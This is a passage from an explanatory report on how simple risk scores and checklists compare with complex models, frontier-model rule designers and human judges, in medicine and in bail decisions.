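One result in the Serbian study was more favorable to simple models. A regression using three facts reached an AUROC of 0.903, compared with 0.881 for a regression using five. The difference could be due to chance, but the smaller model's risk estimates were also closer to the actual outcomes. Most of the predictive power came from a doctor's rating of how well the patient could function before surgery, which left little for a complex model to add. Without that rating, the AUROC of logistic regression fell from 0.881 to 0.779.

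### Foundation models for tables

Newer methods may have widened the gap since many of these studies were done. A foundation model for tabular data learns general patterns from a very large number of tables before it sees a hospital's records. TabPFN, the best-known example, learned from millions of artificial data sets. It uses the records of the hospital's past patients along with the new patient's to make a prediction, without further training.

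Hollmann and colleagues described an improved version of the model in *Nature* in January 2025. On data sets with up to 10,000 rows, the size of many medical studies, it did better in a few seconds than a combination of the strongest older methods did after four hours of tuning. Because the model was trained on many kinds of pattern, it may be less likely to fit chance patterns in a small data set. Avoiding that error is one of the main reasons analysts choose simple models.

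The literature search for the stroke review ended in May 2024 and the one for the ventilator review in November 2024, so neither could include this version. Rudin's 2025 claim that neural networks had made no real progress on noisy problems also needs testing against such models.

But the *Nature* paper does not show how much accuracy a short medical score would lose. Its main comparison rescales the results on each data set, with the best method at 1 and the worst at 0. A large lead on that scale may therefore be a very small difference in AUROC. The tests also covered many subjects besides medicine. No model can predict a fall that is unrelated to anything in the patient's record. The most useful test would compare a tabular foundation model with a newly built score on the same patients, then repeat the comparison at another hospital.

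### Reading images

Simple rules are much less useful when the information is an image. A checklist could include whether a mammogram shows a lump with an irregular edge, but a person or a program has to find the lump first, and nobody has a short rule for finding one in millions of pixels.

The best evidence on what AI can add comes from a Swedish trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports its full results. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to AI-supported screening. In the AI-supported group, an AI system first gave each mammogram a risk score, which helped determine whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

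Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it, and the AI group had no more false alarms. In interim results, AI support reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Doctors later found 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women between screenings in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, a 12% difference that could be due to chance. The trial met its main aim, which was to show that AI support was not worse on this measure by more than a margin chosen beforehand.

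The trial is stronger evidence than most of the studies of scores, because it followed new patients and measured what happened when doctors used the system. But radiologists still read the mammograms, so the trial supports AI as an aid to them, not a replacement. The system was also a specialised image model, so its results don't show how well a frontier model would read the same scans.

Rudin and her colleagues accept that some medical images may require black boxes. In a 2024 paper, they would allow exceptions where nobody has a practical way to build an interpretable model, and where a model is 100% accurate, as in their example of finding lesions in medical images. AI-supported screening in the Swedish trial still missed about a fifth of cancers, so mammography does not meet the second condition, and a hospital that relies on such a model has to keep measuring what it misses.

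Simple rules can still be useful after someone has read the image. Many of the stroke models that Chen and colleagues reviewed combine the patient's age, the severity of the stroke and any earlier disability with a number from 0 to 10 that summarises damage on a brain scan. A hospital could use a complex model to produce that number, which doctors could then add to a points score by hand. The hospital would have to test the two steps separately, because the points score cannot correct an error in reading the scan.

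## How simple rules compare with complex models and judges in criminal justice

Judges who set bail rely largely on short lists of recorded facts, such as a defendant's age and past arrests, so simple rules suit bail decisions much better than they suit reading mammograms. But when a court jails a defendant before trial, nobody learns whether he would have returned to court if released, a problem that most of the medical studies avoid.

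### A bail score with two items

*Simple Rules for Complex Decisions* (Jung, Concannon and colleagues, 2017) tested how much a court would lose by using a score that a judge can add up mentally. It used records of 165,000 non-violent cases from the prosecutor's office of a large American city. In each case a judge either released the defendant without payment or set bail, which often meant jail because many defendants could not pay. The judges released 69% of defendants without payment, and 13.3% of all defendants later missed a court date.

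The method is called select, regress and round. The researchers select a few facts, use logistic regression to find a weight for each, then rescale the weights and round them to whole numbers. For bail, they chose age and past missed court dates, which experts already knew to be good predictors, and the resulting rule fits in a small table. If the regression gives a weight of 1.5 to four or more missed court dates, the largest weight in the model, and 0.93 to one missed date, then rescaling the largest to 10 points makes the other 6.2, which rounds to 6.

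| Age | Points | Court dates missed in the past | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20 | 8 | None | 0 |
| 21 to 25 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 26 to 30 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 31 to 50 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 51 or over | 0 | 4 or more | 10 |

A 23-year-old woman who has missed one court date scores 6 + 6 = 12. This is above the cut-off of 10.5, so the judge would set bail. If she were 27, she would score 10 and be released without bail.

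The table makes some consequences of the cut-off easy to see. Nobody over 50 can score more than 10, so the court would release every defendant of that age, even one who had missed a dozen court dates. It would also release everyone who had never missed one. The exact points also affect the decision. The bail score that Gigerenzer describes uses the same two facts with coarser points, and the two scores disagree about a man of 35 with two missed dates. He scores 4 on Gigerenzer's version, above its cut-off of 3.5, but 10 on this one, just below its cut-off of 10.5.

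Jung and colleagues compared the score with a random forest that used 64 facts about the defendant and the charges. The two did almost equally well at every cut-off the researchers tested. With the cut-off at 10.5, the court would release 84% of defendants without bail instead of 69%, and the share who miss court would rise from 13.3% to an estimated 13.6%.

The score also compared well with individual judges. The data included 23 judges with at least 1,000 cases each, and for nearly all of them, some cut-off on the score would have released more people with fewer missed court dates. This is partly because the judges differed so much. Some released over 90% of defendants and others only about half. As a group, they released young defendants with four or more missed dates about as often as older defendants with one.

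### Outcomes that nobody saw

The 84% comes from applying the score to old records and counting the results. The 13.6% has to be estimated, because the score would release many people for whom a judge set bail, and the records do not show what those people would have done if released without bail.

Jung and colleagues used the actual outcome when the judge's decision matched the score's recommendation. Otherwise, they used a prediction from a regression fitted to a separate set of cases. They illustrate this with five imaginary defendants. The judge and the score agree on the first three. Two were released and came to court, and the third missed court after the judge set bail, so they count as 0, 0 and 1. The judge released the fourth, but the score recommends bail, and the regression predicts a 70% chance that this defendant would miss court on bail. The judge set bail for the fifth, but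 the score recommends release, and the regression predicts a 30% chance that this defendant would miss court if released. The estimated rate of missed court under the score is (0 + 0 + 1 + 0.7 + 0.3) / 5, or 40%.

This works only if people with the same recorded facts would be equally likely to miss court if released, whatever the judge decided. Suppose two 28-year-old men have each missed one court date. One has an employer in the courtroom who vouches for him, and the judge releases him. The other mentions that he is about to leave the state, and the judge sets bail. The two men look identical in the records, so the regression uses the first man's court attendance to predict the second's. If judges often know such things and use them well, the people they hold are riskier than their records suggest, and the estimate for the score is too low.

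The error could be large enough to matter. Of every 1,000 defendants, the score would release at least 150 for whom a judge set bail. If their rate of missing court were ten percentage points higher than the regression predicts, the overall rate would be at least 1.5 points higher.

To check for this, Jung and colleagues repeated the estimate using each judge's cases separately. Some judges had agreed with the score in nearly 80% of cases, so their estimates relied mostly on real outcomes, and these still came out at 12% to 14%. They also tested how much the estimate would change if a hidden trait doubled a defendant's odds of release and either doubled or halved the odds of missing court. The estimate typically moved by about half a percentage point, and a trait that tripled the odds moved it by about one point.

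Both shifts are larger than the reported 0.3-point rise, so the study can't show whether missed court dates would rise or fall slightly. It gives much stronger evidence that the court could halve the number of people facing bail, with perhaps one more missed date per 100 defendants. That finding would be wrong if judges had far better private information than these checks allow for.

### Beyond one city's bail records

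Jung and colleagues also tried the method on 22 public data sets in which the outcome of every case is known. The subjects ranged from credit applications and heart disease to mushrooms and chess positions. A standard statistical procedure chose the facts, and each score used at most five of them, with weights between −3 and 3. The scores had an average AUROC of 0.87, about the same as regressions that used every available fact (38 on average). Random forests averaged 0.92.

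The near-perfect match in the bail data was therefore better than the method's usual result. Some of these data sets, such as the chess positions, lack the noise that helps simple rules, while the bail data have plenty of it.

The paper also gives a formula for the loss. It treats dropping facts and rounding weights as if they added random error to a more exact score:

AUROC of the simple score = Φ( Φ⁻¹(AUROC of the exact score) / √(1 + γ) )

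Φ turns a position on a standard bell curve into the share of the distribution below that position, and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse. γ is the variance of the added error divided by the variance of the exact scores among people with the same outcome. In the 22 data sets, γ averaged 0.22. At that value, an exact score's AUROC drops from 0.90 to about 0.88, or from 0.70 to about 0.68.

The formula assumes that both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width. The exact score in these calculations is also a regression, so the formula doesn't account for patterns that a random forest can find but a regression can't. That may be why the predicted losses are smaller than the average gap of 0.05 between the simple scores and the forests.

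Results for released prisoners are similar. Zeng, Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction*, used records of 33,796 people who left prison in 15 American states in 1994. They predicted six outcomes, including arrest within three years for any crime and for a drug offence. Their points scores were often as accurate as the best black-box models. Standard methods for building decision trees did worse, and some of the trees were hard to read, so the type of simple rule a court chooses matters.

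All the methods in that study received the same 48 yes-or-no facts, such as whether a prisoner was 18 to 24 on release. Simplifying ages and counts this way could hide patterns that only a complex model would use, so Zeng and colleagues also ran the methods with the exact numbers added. Most results barely changed, but one complex method improved by 7.7% at predicting arrests for fatal violence.

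### What a complex model can add

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017; journal version 2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues provide the best-known evidence for using a complex model. They studied 758,027 defendants in New York City, where the law requires judges to consider only whether a defendant will come back to court. Their model combined many small decision trees. They estimated that using its ranking to choose whom to jail would have reduced missed court dates by 24.7% with the same number of people jailed, or reduced the number jailed by 41.8% with no more missed dates.

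These estimates also depend on what jailed people would have done if released, so the researchers made a comparison that avoids this problem. Which judge hears a case in New York depends largely on who is working that day, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants. The next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer and had 9.9% fewer missed court dates. If the most lenient judges had jailed that many more people, choosing those the model ranked as riskiest, missed court dates would have fallen by 20.1%. The additional people jailed in this calculation were all released in reality, so the records show how they behaved.

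"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" provides strong evidence that judges rank defendants badly by risk, but weaker evidence that courts need a complex model. Kleinberg and colleagues report that their model's gains were 25% larger than those from logistic regression. If the model would prevent 24.7% of missed court dates, a regression would prevent roughly 20%, so most of the benefit would come from using any good statistical ranking.

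The complex model's advantage over the regression was greatest for the riskiest defendants. The two methods' lists of the riskiest 1% overlapped by only 30.6%, compared with 73% for their lists of the riskiest quarter. Among released defendants who were on only one of the 1% lists, 54.4% of the complex model's picks missed court, compared with 40% of the regression's. A court therefore has more reason to use a complex model when it wants to detain very few people than when it is deciding about defendants of middling risk.

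Kleinberg and colleagues did not test a score that a judge could work out by hand. But New York's judges already had one, a six-item checklist from a local non-profit that covered things like a phone, a local address and earlier warrants. The model's gains were therefore measured against judges who could already consult a simple rule. The study does not show how a better rule, or one that judges had to follow, would have performed.

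The amount of data may explain why complexity helped in New York but not in the city Jung and colleagues studied. Jung's random forest was trained on about 38,000 released defendants, and the New York model on more than 300,000. New York's data also included violent offences. The best way to settle the question would be to test the two-item score and the New York model on the same defendants, which nobody has done.

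A report by the UChicago Crime Lab (2024) reanalyzed the New York data using a method from the economist Ashesh Rambachan that allows for case details only the judge can see. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in court, describes Rambachan's own results on these data. He estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes about risk. Replacing their decisions with a model's where those mistakes occurred was a clear improvement, but whether replacing every decision was better depended on how one weighs jail against missed court dates.

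### How well the tools in use predict

Most risk scores that courts use today are fairly simple. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that most come from older statistical methods. The only system they found in use that relies on advanced machine learning is a random forest at Pennsylvania's parole board. Even COMPAS seems to be close to a weighted sum.

The cited studies found AUROCs from 0.64 to 0.73 for six tools that courts use before trial. For nine sentencing tools, AUROCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people, and from 0.42, which is worse than guessing, to 0.82 in smaller studies. The New York model's AUROC was 0.707, within the range for the older pretrial tools. This comparison is rough because the populations differ, but it suggests that missed court dates and new arrests are hard to predict with any method.

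Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say the evidence is mixed on whether machine learning predicts crime better than older methods. They think this may be because courts record few facts about each person, so complex models have little data to use. They also criticise the studies because very few report calibration and many measure reoffending by new arrests. Missed court dates are a more reliable outcome, because the court itself records them.

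### Whether judges decide differently with a score

Even an accurate risk score affects decisions only if judges use it, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. One analysis they cite combined 22 studies and found an odds ratio of 0.63 for incarceration, which would reduce a 30% rate to about 21%. That reduction would be substantial if real, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Virginia introduced a sentencing tool in 2003, and the effect of the tool's recommendations shrank over time.

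Judges do respond to recommendations in some cases. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. A recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, though the effect across all cases could still be small. Albright attributes the increase to a change in the consequences judges face for their decisions. Presumably a judge who releases someone on a tool's advice has less to fear if the defendant commits a crime.

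The best evidence comes from a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports on 1,891 cases, about 40% of those in the trial. The assessment uses age and criminal history to score a defendant's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula then turns the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or release on a signature. The judge saw the recommendation only in randomly selected cases, but the researchers calculated it for every case, so the formula's recommendations can be compared with the judge's decisions.

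| Share of cases | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| The tool recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| The judge set cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| The judge's decision differed from the recommendation | 30.1% | 24.5% |

Judges who saw the recommendation agreed with it somewhat more often, but they set cash bail just as often as before and made about as many mistakes. The researchers count it as a mistake to set cash bail for someone who would have behaved well on release, or to release someone who then misses court or commits a crime.

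Randomisation makes it possible to compare the judges' mistakes without knowing what every defendant would have done. Each group should contain about the same share of people who would miss court if released. If fewer people in one group are released and then miss court, the judges in that group must have set bail for more of the people who would have missed it. The same reasoning applies to people who would have returned to court. The trial can therefore measure the difference in errors between the groups, though it can't count the errors in either one.

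The tool by itself would have done worse than the judges. Following its every recommendation would have led to more unnecessary cash bail, especially for defendants who were not white, without clearly reducing the number of people wrongly released. A language model that the researchers ran on the same cases was also harsher than the judges. For missed court dates, the judges' decisions were better than the tool's if one unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as one missed date. Below that ratio, the data do not show which was better.

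This is a poor result for a well-known simple rule, but much of it may be due to the cut-off. The formula recommended cash bail for over a third of defendants, while the judges set it for a quarter. Jung and colleagues' score looked good partly because they chose a cut-off that would release more people than the judges did. Dane County could keep the same facts and points and recommend cash bail only at higher scores. Ben-Michael and colleagues looked for the best way to combine the tool with the judges' decisions and found that it was to follow the tool only when all three risks were high, but the improvement was tiny.

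### When judges override the score

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no sign that judges who saw the recommendation were good at choosing when to reject it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied this question in more detail in a large mid-Atlantic US city where judges had used a risk score for years and often overrode it.

The researchers compared each judge with the score at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who releases 80% of defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or committed a new crime if the judge had released the 80% with the lowest scores. The comparison therefore measures how well a judge chooses whom to release, and a judge who overrides the score only to be more lenient does not look worse for it.

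By this test, 90% of the judges did worse than the score. Nearly 70% chose their overrides no better than chance. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. But the other 10% of judges did better than the score, which shows that some people can add useful information to a simple rule.

The two groups of judges overrode the score about equally often and used the recorded facts in much the same way. They differed in how they used facts that the score leaves out. When Angelova and colleagues surveyed the judges, the better ones said they paid attention to mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail. The others gave more importance to demographic facts such as race. They were also more likely to hold people for having an address in another state, which predicts little, and they became harsher towards unrelated low-risk defendants after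 hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

This is compatible with the Wisconsin trial, where the judges did better than the tool, because the two studies test different things. Angelova and colleagues hold the release rate fixed, so they test only who ranks defendants better. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the tool with its actual cut-off, so an overly harsh cut-off would worsen its results. A score can rank people better than most judges do and still recommend bail too often.

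The New York data also suggest that judges' private information often does more harm than good. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model to predict the judges' decisions from only the recorded facts. Releasing people in order of their predicted likelihood of release gave better results than the judges' own decisions. Whatever made judges depart from their usual pattern, such as a defendant's appearance or the judge's mood, on average made their decisions worse.

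A court that responded by letting only its best judges override the score would have trouble identifying them. The court eventually finds out whether overriding the score to release someone was a mistake, but it never finds out whether overriding it to jail someone was. Angelova and colleagues needed many cases and near-random assignment to judges to get around this problem. A small county with three judges could not repeat their analysis, but it could require a written reason for each override and check whether the same weak reasons recur.

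### Inconsistent magistrates and incomplete records

A written score gives the same answer whenever the recorded facts are the same. The Texas magistrates whom Manchanda and colleagues studied were much less consistent. The study, published in August 2026, covers 22,361 cases in which 21 magistrates in Harris County, which includes Houston, decided whether defendants could go home without paying bail. The researchers matched each case with a similar one decided by the same magistrate and a similar one decided by another, giving the most weight to important facts such as age and type of offence. The two decisions agreed 76% of the time when the same magistrate made both, and about 55% of the time when different magistrates did.

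Manchanda and colleagues describe 55% as close to random guessing, but the level of agreement expected by chance depends on how often magistrates release defendants without payment, which they did in only 17.5% of the cases. Two magistrates who each did so at random at that rate would agree about 71% of the time. A figure as low as 55% probably reflects very different release rates among magistrates, or the way the researchers sampled the cases. The gap between 76% and 55% is more informative than either number.

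For 17 of the 21 magistrates, a small decision tree with at most five questions in a row matched at least 85% of rulings. But the researchers first removed the roughly 18% of cases that no good simple tree could explain, which makes the match look better than it was. The share removed ranged from 2% to 33%, depending on the magistrate.

In one of the 100 unexplained cases the researchers read, someone had ticked the boxes for two kinds of bail order that can't both apply. In two others, the defendants faced the same charge of assaulting a family member. The magistrate released the one who had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle, but not the one who had repeatedly punched his wife and hit their baby.

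Form errors and missing details may not have caused all the unusual rulings. The researchers did not report reading a similar sample of cases that the trees did explain, and those files may contain just as many errors and unrecorded details.

Even so, the files show the limits of a simple rule. If clerks recorded how badly the victim was hurt, designers could add that to the score. Errors and missing records from other counties would distort a random forest's predictions as well as a two-item score, but with the score a defendant's lawyer has only two facts to check.

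## How well frontier models design rules

A two-item bail score can work well if it uses the right two items, but experts can take months to pick them by hand. Frontier models might do this faster because they know a lot about medicine, law and engineering. Researchers have tested this idea mostly on old records. The most detailed test is of AgentScore, a system for building clinical checklists that Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

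### How AgentScore builds a checklist

AgentScore limits a checklist to six lines, each worth one point, and allows only certain kinds of line. A line can compare a measurement with a threshold or range, or record a plain fact, such as whether the patient is on a ventilator. It can also use a ratio or difference between two measurements, a change over time, a count of several signs, or a short combination with "and" or "or". For example, one checklist that predicts which intensive-care patients will need drugs to raise their blood pressure gives a point if the heart rate divided by the mean blood pressure is at least 1.5. A patient with a heart rate of 120 and a mean pressure of 75 gets the point.

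Even with these limits, there are too many possible lines to test them all. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues estimate that 50 measurements allow about 7.6 trillion, which would take 24,000 years at a tenth of a second each. So they use a language model, GPT-5 in the main tests, to suggest lines that make medical sense. They give the model a description of the task, the names of the measurements and summary statistics, but no individual patient records. It suggests one to three lines at a time, for up to 100 rounds.

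A fixed program then tests each line by itself on patient data, and the line passes if its AUROC is at least 0.60. For a yes-or-no line, the AUROC is the average of the share of people with the outcome who meet the line and the share of people without the outcome who don't. If half of the patients who died meet a line and three-quarters of the survivors don't, its AUROC is (0.50 + 0.75) / 2, or about 0.63, so it passes.

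This test removes rare warning signs, even strong ones. Suppose 5% of the patients who died had just started chemotherapy, compared with 0.5% of the survivors. The sign is ten times as common among those who died, but its AUROC is only (0.05 + 0.995) / 2, or about 0.52, so the program rejects it. A checklist built this way would miss the young man on chemotherapy, just as CURB-65 does.

The program also rejects lines that nearly duplicate one it has already kept. Among patients who had the outcome, it divides the number who meet both lines by the number who meet at least one. It normally rejects the new line if this ratio exceeds a limit, which the paper gives as 0.9 in one place and 0.95 in another.

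In a separate call, the language model then checks whether each surviving line is clinically plausible. This step can only remove lines. Finally, the model proposes a checklist from the remaining lines, the program reports how well the checklist predicts, and the model swaps lines in and out over several rounds. The program keeps the version that predicts best on patients set aside for this purpose.

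The program also sets how many points count as high-risk. By default, it picks the threshold that maximises the share of true cases the checklist catches plus the share of other patients it correctly leaves alone. This relies on an unstated judgement about how bad each kind of error is. In the British cystic fibrosis data, 4.9% of patients died, so the default treats one missed death as about as bad as 19 false alarms. In the pneumonia data, 46% of patients had a long hospital stay, so it treats a missed long stay as only slightly worse than one false alarm. Users can choose a different criterion, and a hospital should do so if its doctors weigh the errors differently.

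One run takes about 220 calls to the model and costs just over a dollar. That makes the design stage far cheaper than months of an expert's time, but people still have to prepare the data and examine the result.

### How accurate its checklists are

Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues tested AgentScore on eight tasks, using records from a Boston hospital and from intensive-care units in 208 American hospitals. Four of the tasks were to predict long stays, and two were to predict death in different groups of heart patients. The other two were to predict kidney injury and the need for drugs to raise blood pressure.

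| Method | What it produces | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | At most four questions in a row | 0.73 |
| Logistic regression | A weighted sum with decimals | 0.72 |
| AutoScore | A points score with a maximum of 100 | 0.72 |
| AgentScore | A checklist of up to six lines | 0.71 |
| FasterRisk | A short score with weights of −1, 0 or 1 | 0.68 |
| Optimal Checklists, an earlier method | A checklist of up to six lines | 0.62 |
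| Language model without data checks | A checklist | 0.59 |

The checklists were almost as accurate as regression. They were slightly better on kidney injury, blood-pressure drugs and the two death tasks, and slightly worse on all four long-stay tasks. But the regression used only the latest value of each measurement, while AgentScore could also use ratios and changes over time.

AgentScore compares less favorably with the decision tree, which is also a simple rule. A standard algorithm built each tree in about six seconds or less without a language model. A hospital that cared only about accuracy would have had no reason to use a language model on these tasks. AgentScore's advantage is over other methods that produce checklists or very short scores. The main comparison also leaves out random forests and neural networks, so it does not show how much accuracy a checklist loses compared with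 a complex model.

The kidney checklist may do worse in practice than its result suggests. It gives a point for high creatinine, a blood measurement that doctors use to diagnose kidney injury. The data include measurements taken up to ten days after admission, so some of the high readings may come from injuries that had already begun. This could have improved the results of every method in the table.

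In one of two external validations, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues used AgentScore to build a checklist for deaths in intensive care from one hospital's records, then tested it on another's. It predicted deaths better than SOFA and SAPS-I, two established severity scores. Optimal Checklists did slightly better still on the same patients, with an AUROC of 0.759 against AgentScore's 0.738. So a newly fitted checklist can beat the old scores without a language model.

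In the other, they built a checklist from British cystic fibrosis records and tested it on Canadian patients. It predicted deaths better than both the guidelines for lung transplant referral and a common rule that flags anyone with lung function below 30% of the predicted level, but its AUROC was only 0.60. The outcome was recorded for 32% of the Canadian patients but only 4.9% of the British ones, so the two registries may not have measured the same thing.

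### The cystic fibrosis checklist applied to one patient

Suppose a 24-year-old woman with cystic fibrosis has lung function at 44% of the predicted level. Her best result in the past five years was 54%, and she has had ten days of intravenous antibiotics in hospital this year. AgentScore's checklist classes patients as high-risk if their score reaches two points.

| Line | The patient | Points |
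|---|---|---|
| Lung function has declined at least 15% from its five-year best | Fell from 54% to 44% | 0 or 1 |
| Lung function is 50% or less | 44% | 1 |
| Lung function is 30% or less | 44% | 0 |
| At least 15 days of intravenous antibiotics in hospital, or 20 at home | 10 days in hospital | 0 |
| Total | | 1 or 2 |

Her result depends on whether "15% decline" means percentage points or a share of her earlier level. She has lost ten percentage points, which is 19% of her earlier level, so she meets the threshold only on the second reading. The printed checklist does not define the term, so two careful doctors could class her differently. A hospital would need to settle the definition before using the checklist.

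Since anyone at 30% or less also meets the 50% line and so always has two points, the checklist is equivalent to these instructions:

- At 30% or less, the patient is high-risk.
- Above 30% and up to 50%, the patient is high-risk after either a large decline or a long course of antibiotics.
- Above 50%, the patient is high-risk only after both.

Written this way, the checklist flags everyone the older 30% rule flags, plus some patients with better lung function. Counting very poor lung function twice may be sensible, and the program's test for duplicates would not usually prevent it. For example, if 60 of the patients who died had lung function of 50% or less, and 40 of those had 30% or less, the overlap would be 40/60, or 0.67, well under the limit.

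The same thing happens in a checklist for long stays in intensive care. Three of its six lines come from one test of consciousness, covering speech, eye opening and movement, and a patient with three points counts as high-risk. A patient who scores below the maximum on each of the three is therefore high-risk regardless of their blood pressure, heart rate or blood count.

The paper also gives two different time frames for the cystic fibrosis checklist. The main text says it predicts death within one year, but the checklist's caption and the list of tasks both say three years. Three years is probably correct, since it appears in two places. A doctor would still need to be certain, because a patient likely to die within a year may need a transplant referral much sooner than one likely to die within three.

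### What clinicians thought of the checklists

Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues asked 18 clinicians from six countries to compare AgentScore's checklists with scores from FasterRisk on four tasks. Sixteen had at least six years' experience. The clinicians did not know which method produced each rule, and the researchers told them to assume that both predicted equally well.

Clinicians preferred AgentScore's checklist in 85% of comparisons on how closely it matched the reasoning in clinical guidelines, 71% on ease of use at the bedside, and 81% on which they would rather deploy. Asked for an overall preference, 12 clinicians chose AgentScore, one chose FasterRisk and five chose neither. These are opinions of the rules on paper, and nobody measured how quickly or accurately the clinicians used them.

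The comparison may also have put FasterRisk at a disadvantage, because the clinicians seem to have judged a more complicated kind of score than the one that reached 0.68 in the accuracy tests. Some complained about adding weights such as 3 and 5, but the researchers allowed FasterRisk only weights of −1, 0 and 1 in those tests. Larger weights might have made FasterRisk more accurate as well as harder to use.

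The survey also asked clinicians whether they would trust a score generated by AI. Average trust was 2.7 on a scale from 1 to 5, but rose to 4.4 for a score externally validated on 50,000 patients. None of AgentScore's external validations was nearly that large.

### Decision trees written with little or no data

A hospital that treats a rare disease may have too little patient data to fit a rule, but it could ask a model to write one from general knowledge. Knauer, Brisson and colleagues first tried this in 2024 with four leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (*Oh LLM, I'm Asking Thee, Please Give Me a Decision Tree*, 2025). They gave each model only the names of the available facts and the outcome to predict, and asked for a decision tree with at most two questions in a row.

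The study used 15 small data sets to compare the models' trees with trees that an algorithm had fitted to two-thirds of the records. It scored them by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a rule misses cases or raises false alarms. The fitted trees typically scored 0.15 to 0.22 higher, but the models' trees did better on 27% of the data sets.

Some of the failures would have been easy to catch with data. When the task was to identify the party of members of Congress from their votes in 1984, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's tree scored 0.11, compared with 0.94 for the fitted tree. A score that low means the tree was wrong about most members, so a few records would have been enough to reveal the problem, and reversing the tree's answers would have made it a good tree.

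The models may have seen some of the public data sets during training, and Knauer and colleagues found signs that at least one model had partly memorised 62% of them. But memorisation can't explain the best results. Two of the data sets were private medical records on recovery from knee injuries and from other physical trauma. On the trauma data, the trees from all four models scored about 0.6, against 0.45 for the fitted tree. On the knee data, GPT-4o's tree was clearly better than the fitted one, but the other three were no better.

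*Zero-Shot Decision Tree Construction via Large Language Models* (Carrasco, Urrutia and Abeliuk, 2025) describes a method for building a decision tree one question at a time. GPT-4o mini suggests a way to split cases on each fact and estimates how likely the outcome is on each side, and a program uses those estimates to pick the best split. The best such tree for diabetes was right 75% of the time, compared with 79% for the best tree fitted to all the training data. The gaps were much larger on the other tasks: 56% against 76% for loan repayment, 50% against 94% for telling sunny from rainy weather, and 42% against 73% for whether Chileans approved of their president.

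Part of the problem may be how the program picks a split. It calculates an impurity for each side, which is the chance that two people drawn from that side have different outcomes. An ordinary algorithm averages the two impurities, weighted by the number of people on each side, but a model without data does not have those numbers. Carrasco and colleagues instead use the harmonic mean, which favors questions that settle a few cases and leave the rest uncertain. For example, if 99% of people on one side have the outcome and 60% on the other do, the impurities are 0.02 and 0.48, and their harmonic mean is 0.04. A split into groups where 85% and 15% have the outcome has an impurity of about 0.26 on both sides, so the program would choose the first split. But the second split is far more useful if the 99% side contains only one person in a hundred.

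The same model sometimes did better when it judged cases directly. It classified 88% of the weather records correctly one by one, although its best tree was no better than guessing. On diabetes, it got 51% of cases right by judging them directly and 75% with the tree. So a model's knowledge of a subject does not always carry over into a rule, but writing a rule can sometimes make better use of that knowledge than judging cases directly.

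In October 2026, Qiu, Du and colleagues added a few real examples in *From Prompts to Trees*. They ask a model to propose separate questions, such as whether someone is at least 20, and to rate its confidence in each. A program uses the examples to arrange the questions into a tree, starting with those the model rated highest. The model then reviews each endpoint and can change the prediction there if it is more than 70% confident in a different answer.

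With two examples of each outcome, these trees were right 75% of the time on average across eight data sets. Qiu and colleagues also reran the two methods that use no data, and the 2024 method averaged 63% and the 2025 one 56%. Ordinary algorithms given the same examples reached 68% with logistic regression and 64% with a decision tree. They used Qwen2.5-72B, a model well behind the frontier by October 2026, so the gain came from combining a model's knowledge with data rather than from an especially capable model.

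The advantage shrinks with more data. On a data set about nursery-school applications, the method was right 76% of the time with three examples in total, compared with 51% for logistic regression. With 48 examples, it reached 84% and regression reached 86%. On the diabetes data, the tree stopped improving after eight examples, possibly because the model had suggested too few useful questions.

### Giving learned rules back to a model

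A rule can also use conditions that need judgement, such as whether a hotel review sounds too vague to be genuine. In *RLIE*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write up to ten rules of this kind for each of six tasks, including spotting fake reviews and predicting which of two posts people would share more. For each text, the model decides whether each rule points to yes, points to no or does not apply. A logistic regression learns a weight for each rule, and the model then writes new rules for the cases the regression gets most wrong.

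The researchers compared two ways to use the finished rules. Either the regression added up the weighted answers, or the language model was given the rules and decided for itself. The regression had the best or joint-best F1 on all six tasks. On fake reviews, the regression was right 71% of the time and the model 65%, and telling the model the weights did not help.

The model did no better on the reviews when it was also told the regression's answer. It still got 65% right, whereas copying that answer every time would have given 71%, or about 19 more correct answers on the test set of 300 reviews. Yang and colleagues conclude that models should write rules and judge individual conditions, and that a statistical method should combine the results.

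GPT-4o mini was a small model even in 2025, so a current frontier model might combine the rules better. The result also concerns the mixed arrangement, in which a model fills in a fixed rule, so a hospital using such rules would still depend on a model for each patient.

### Rules for data centres and machines

In engineering, a rule designed by a model is already in daily use at Google, which has to assign each computing job to a machine with enough free processing power and memory. If a machine runs out of memory while half its processors are idle, no other job can use those processors. Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to look for a better way to choose machines. In this system, language models repeatedly rewrite a piece of code and an automatic test scores each version.

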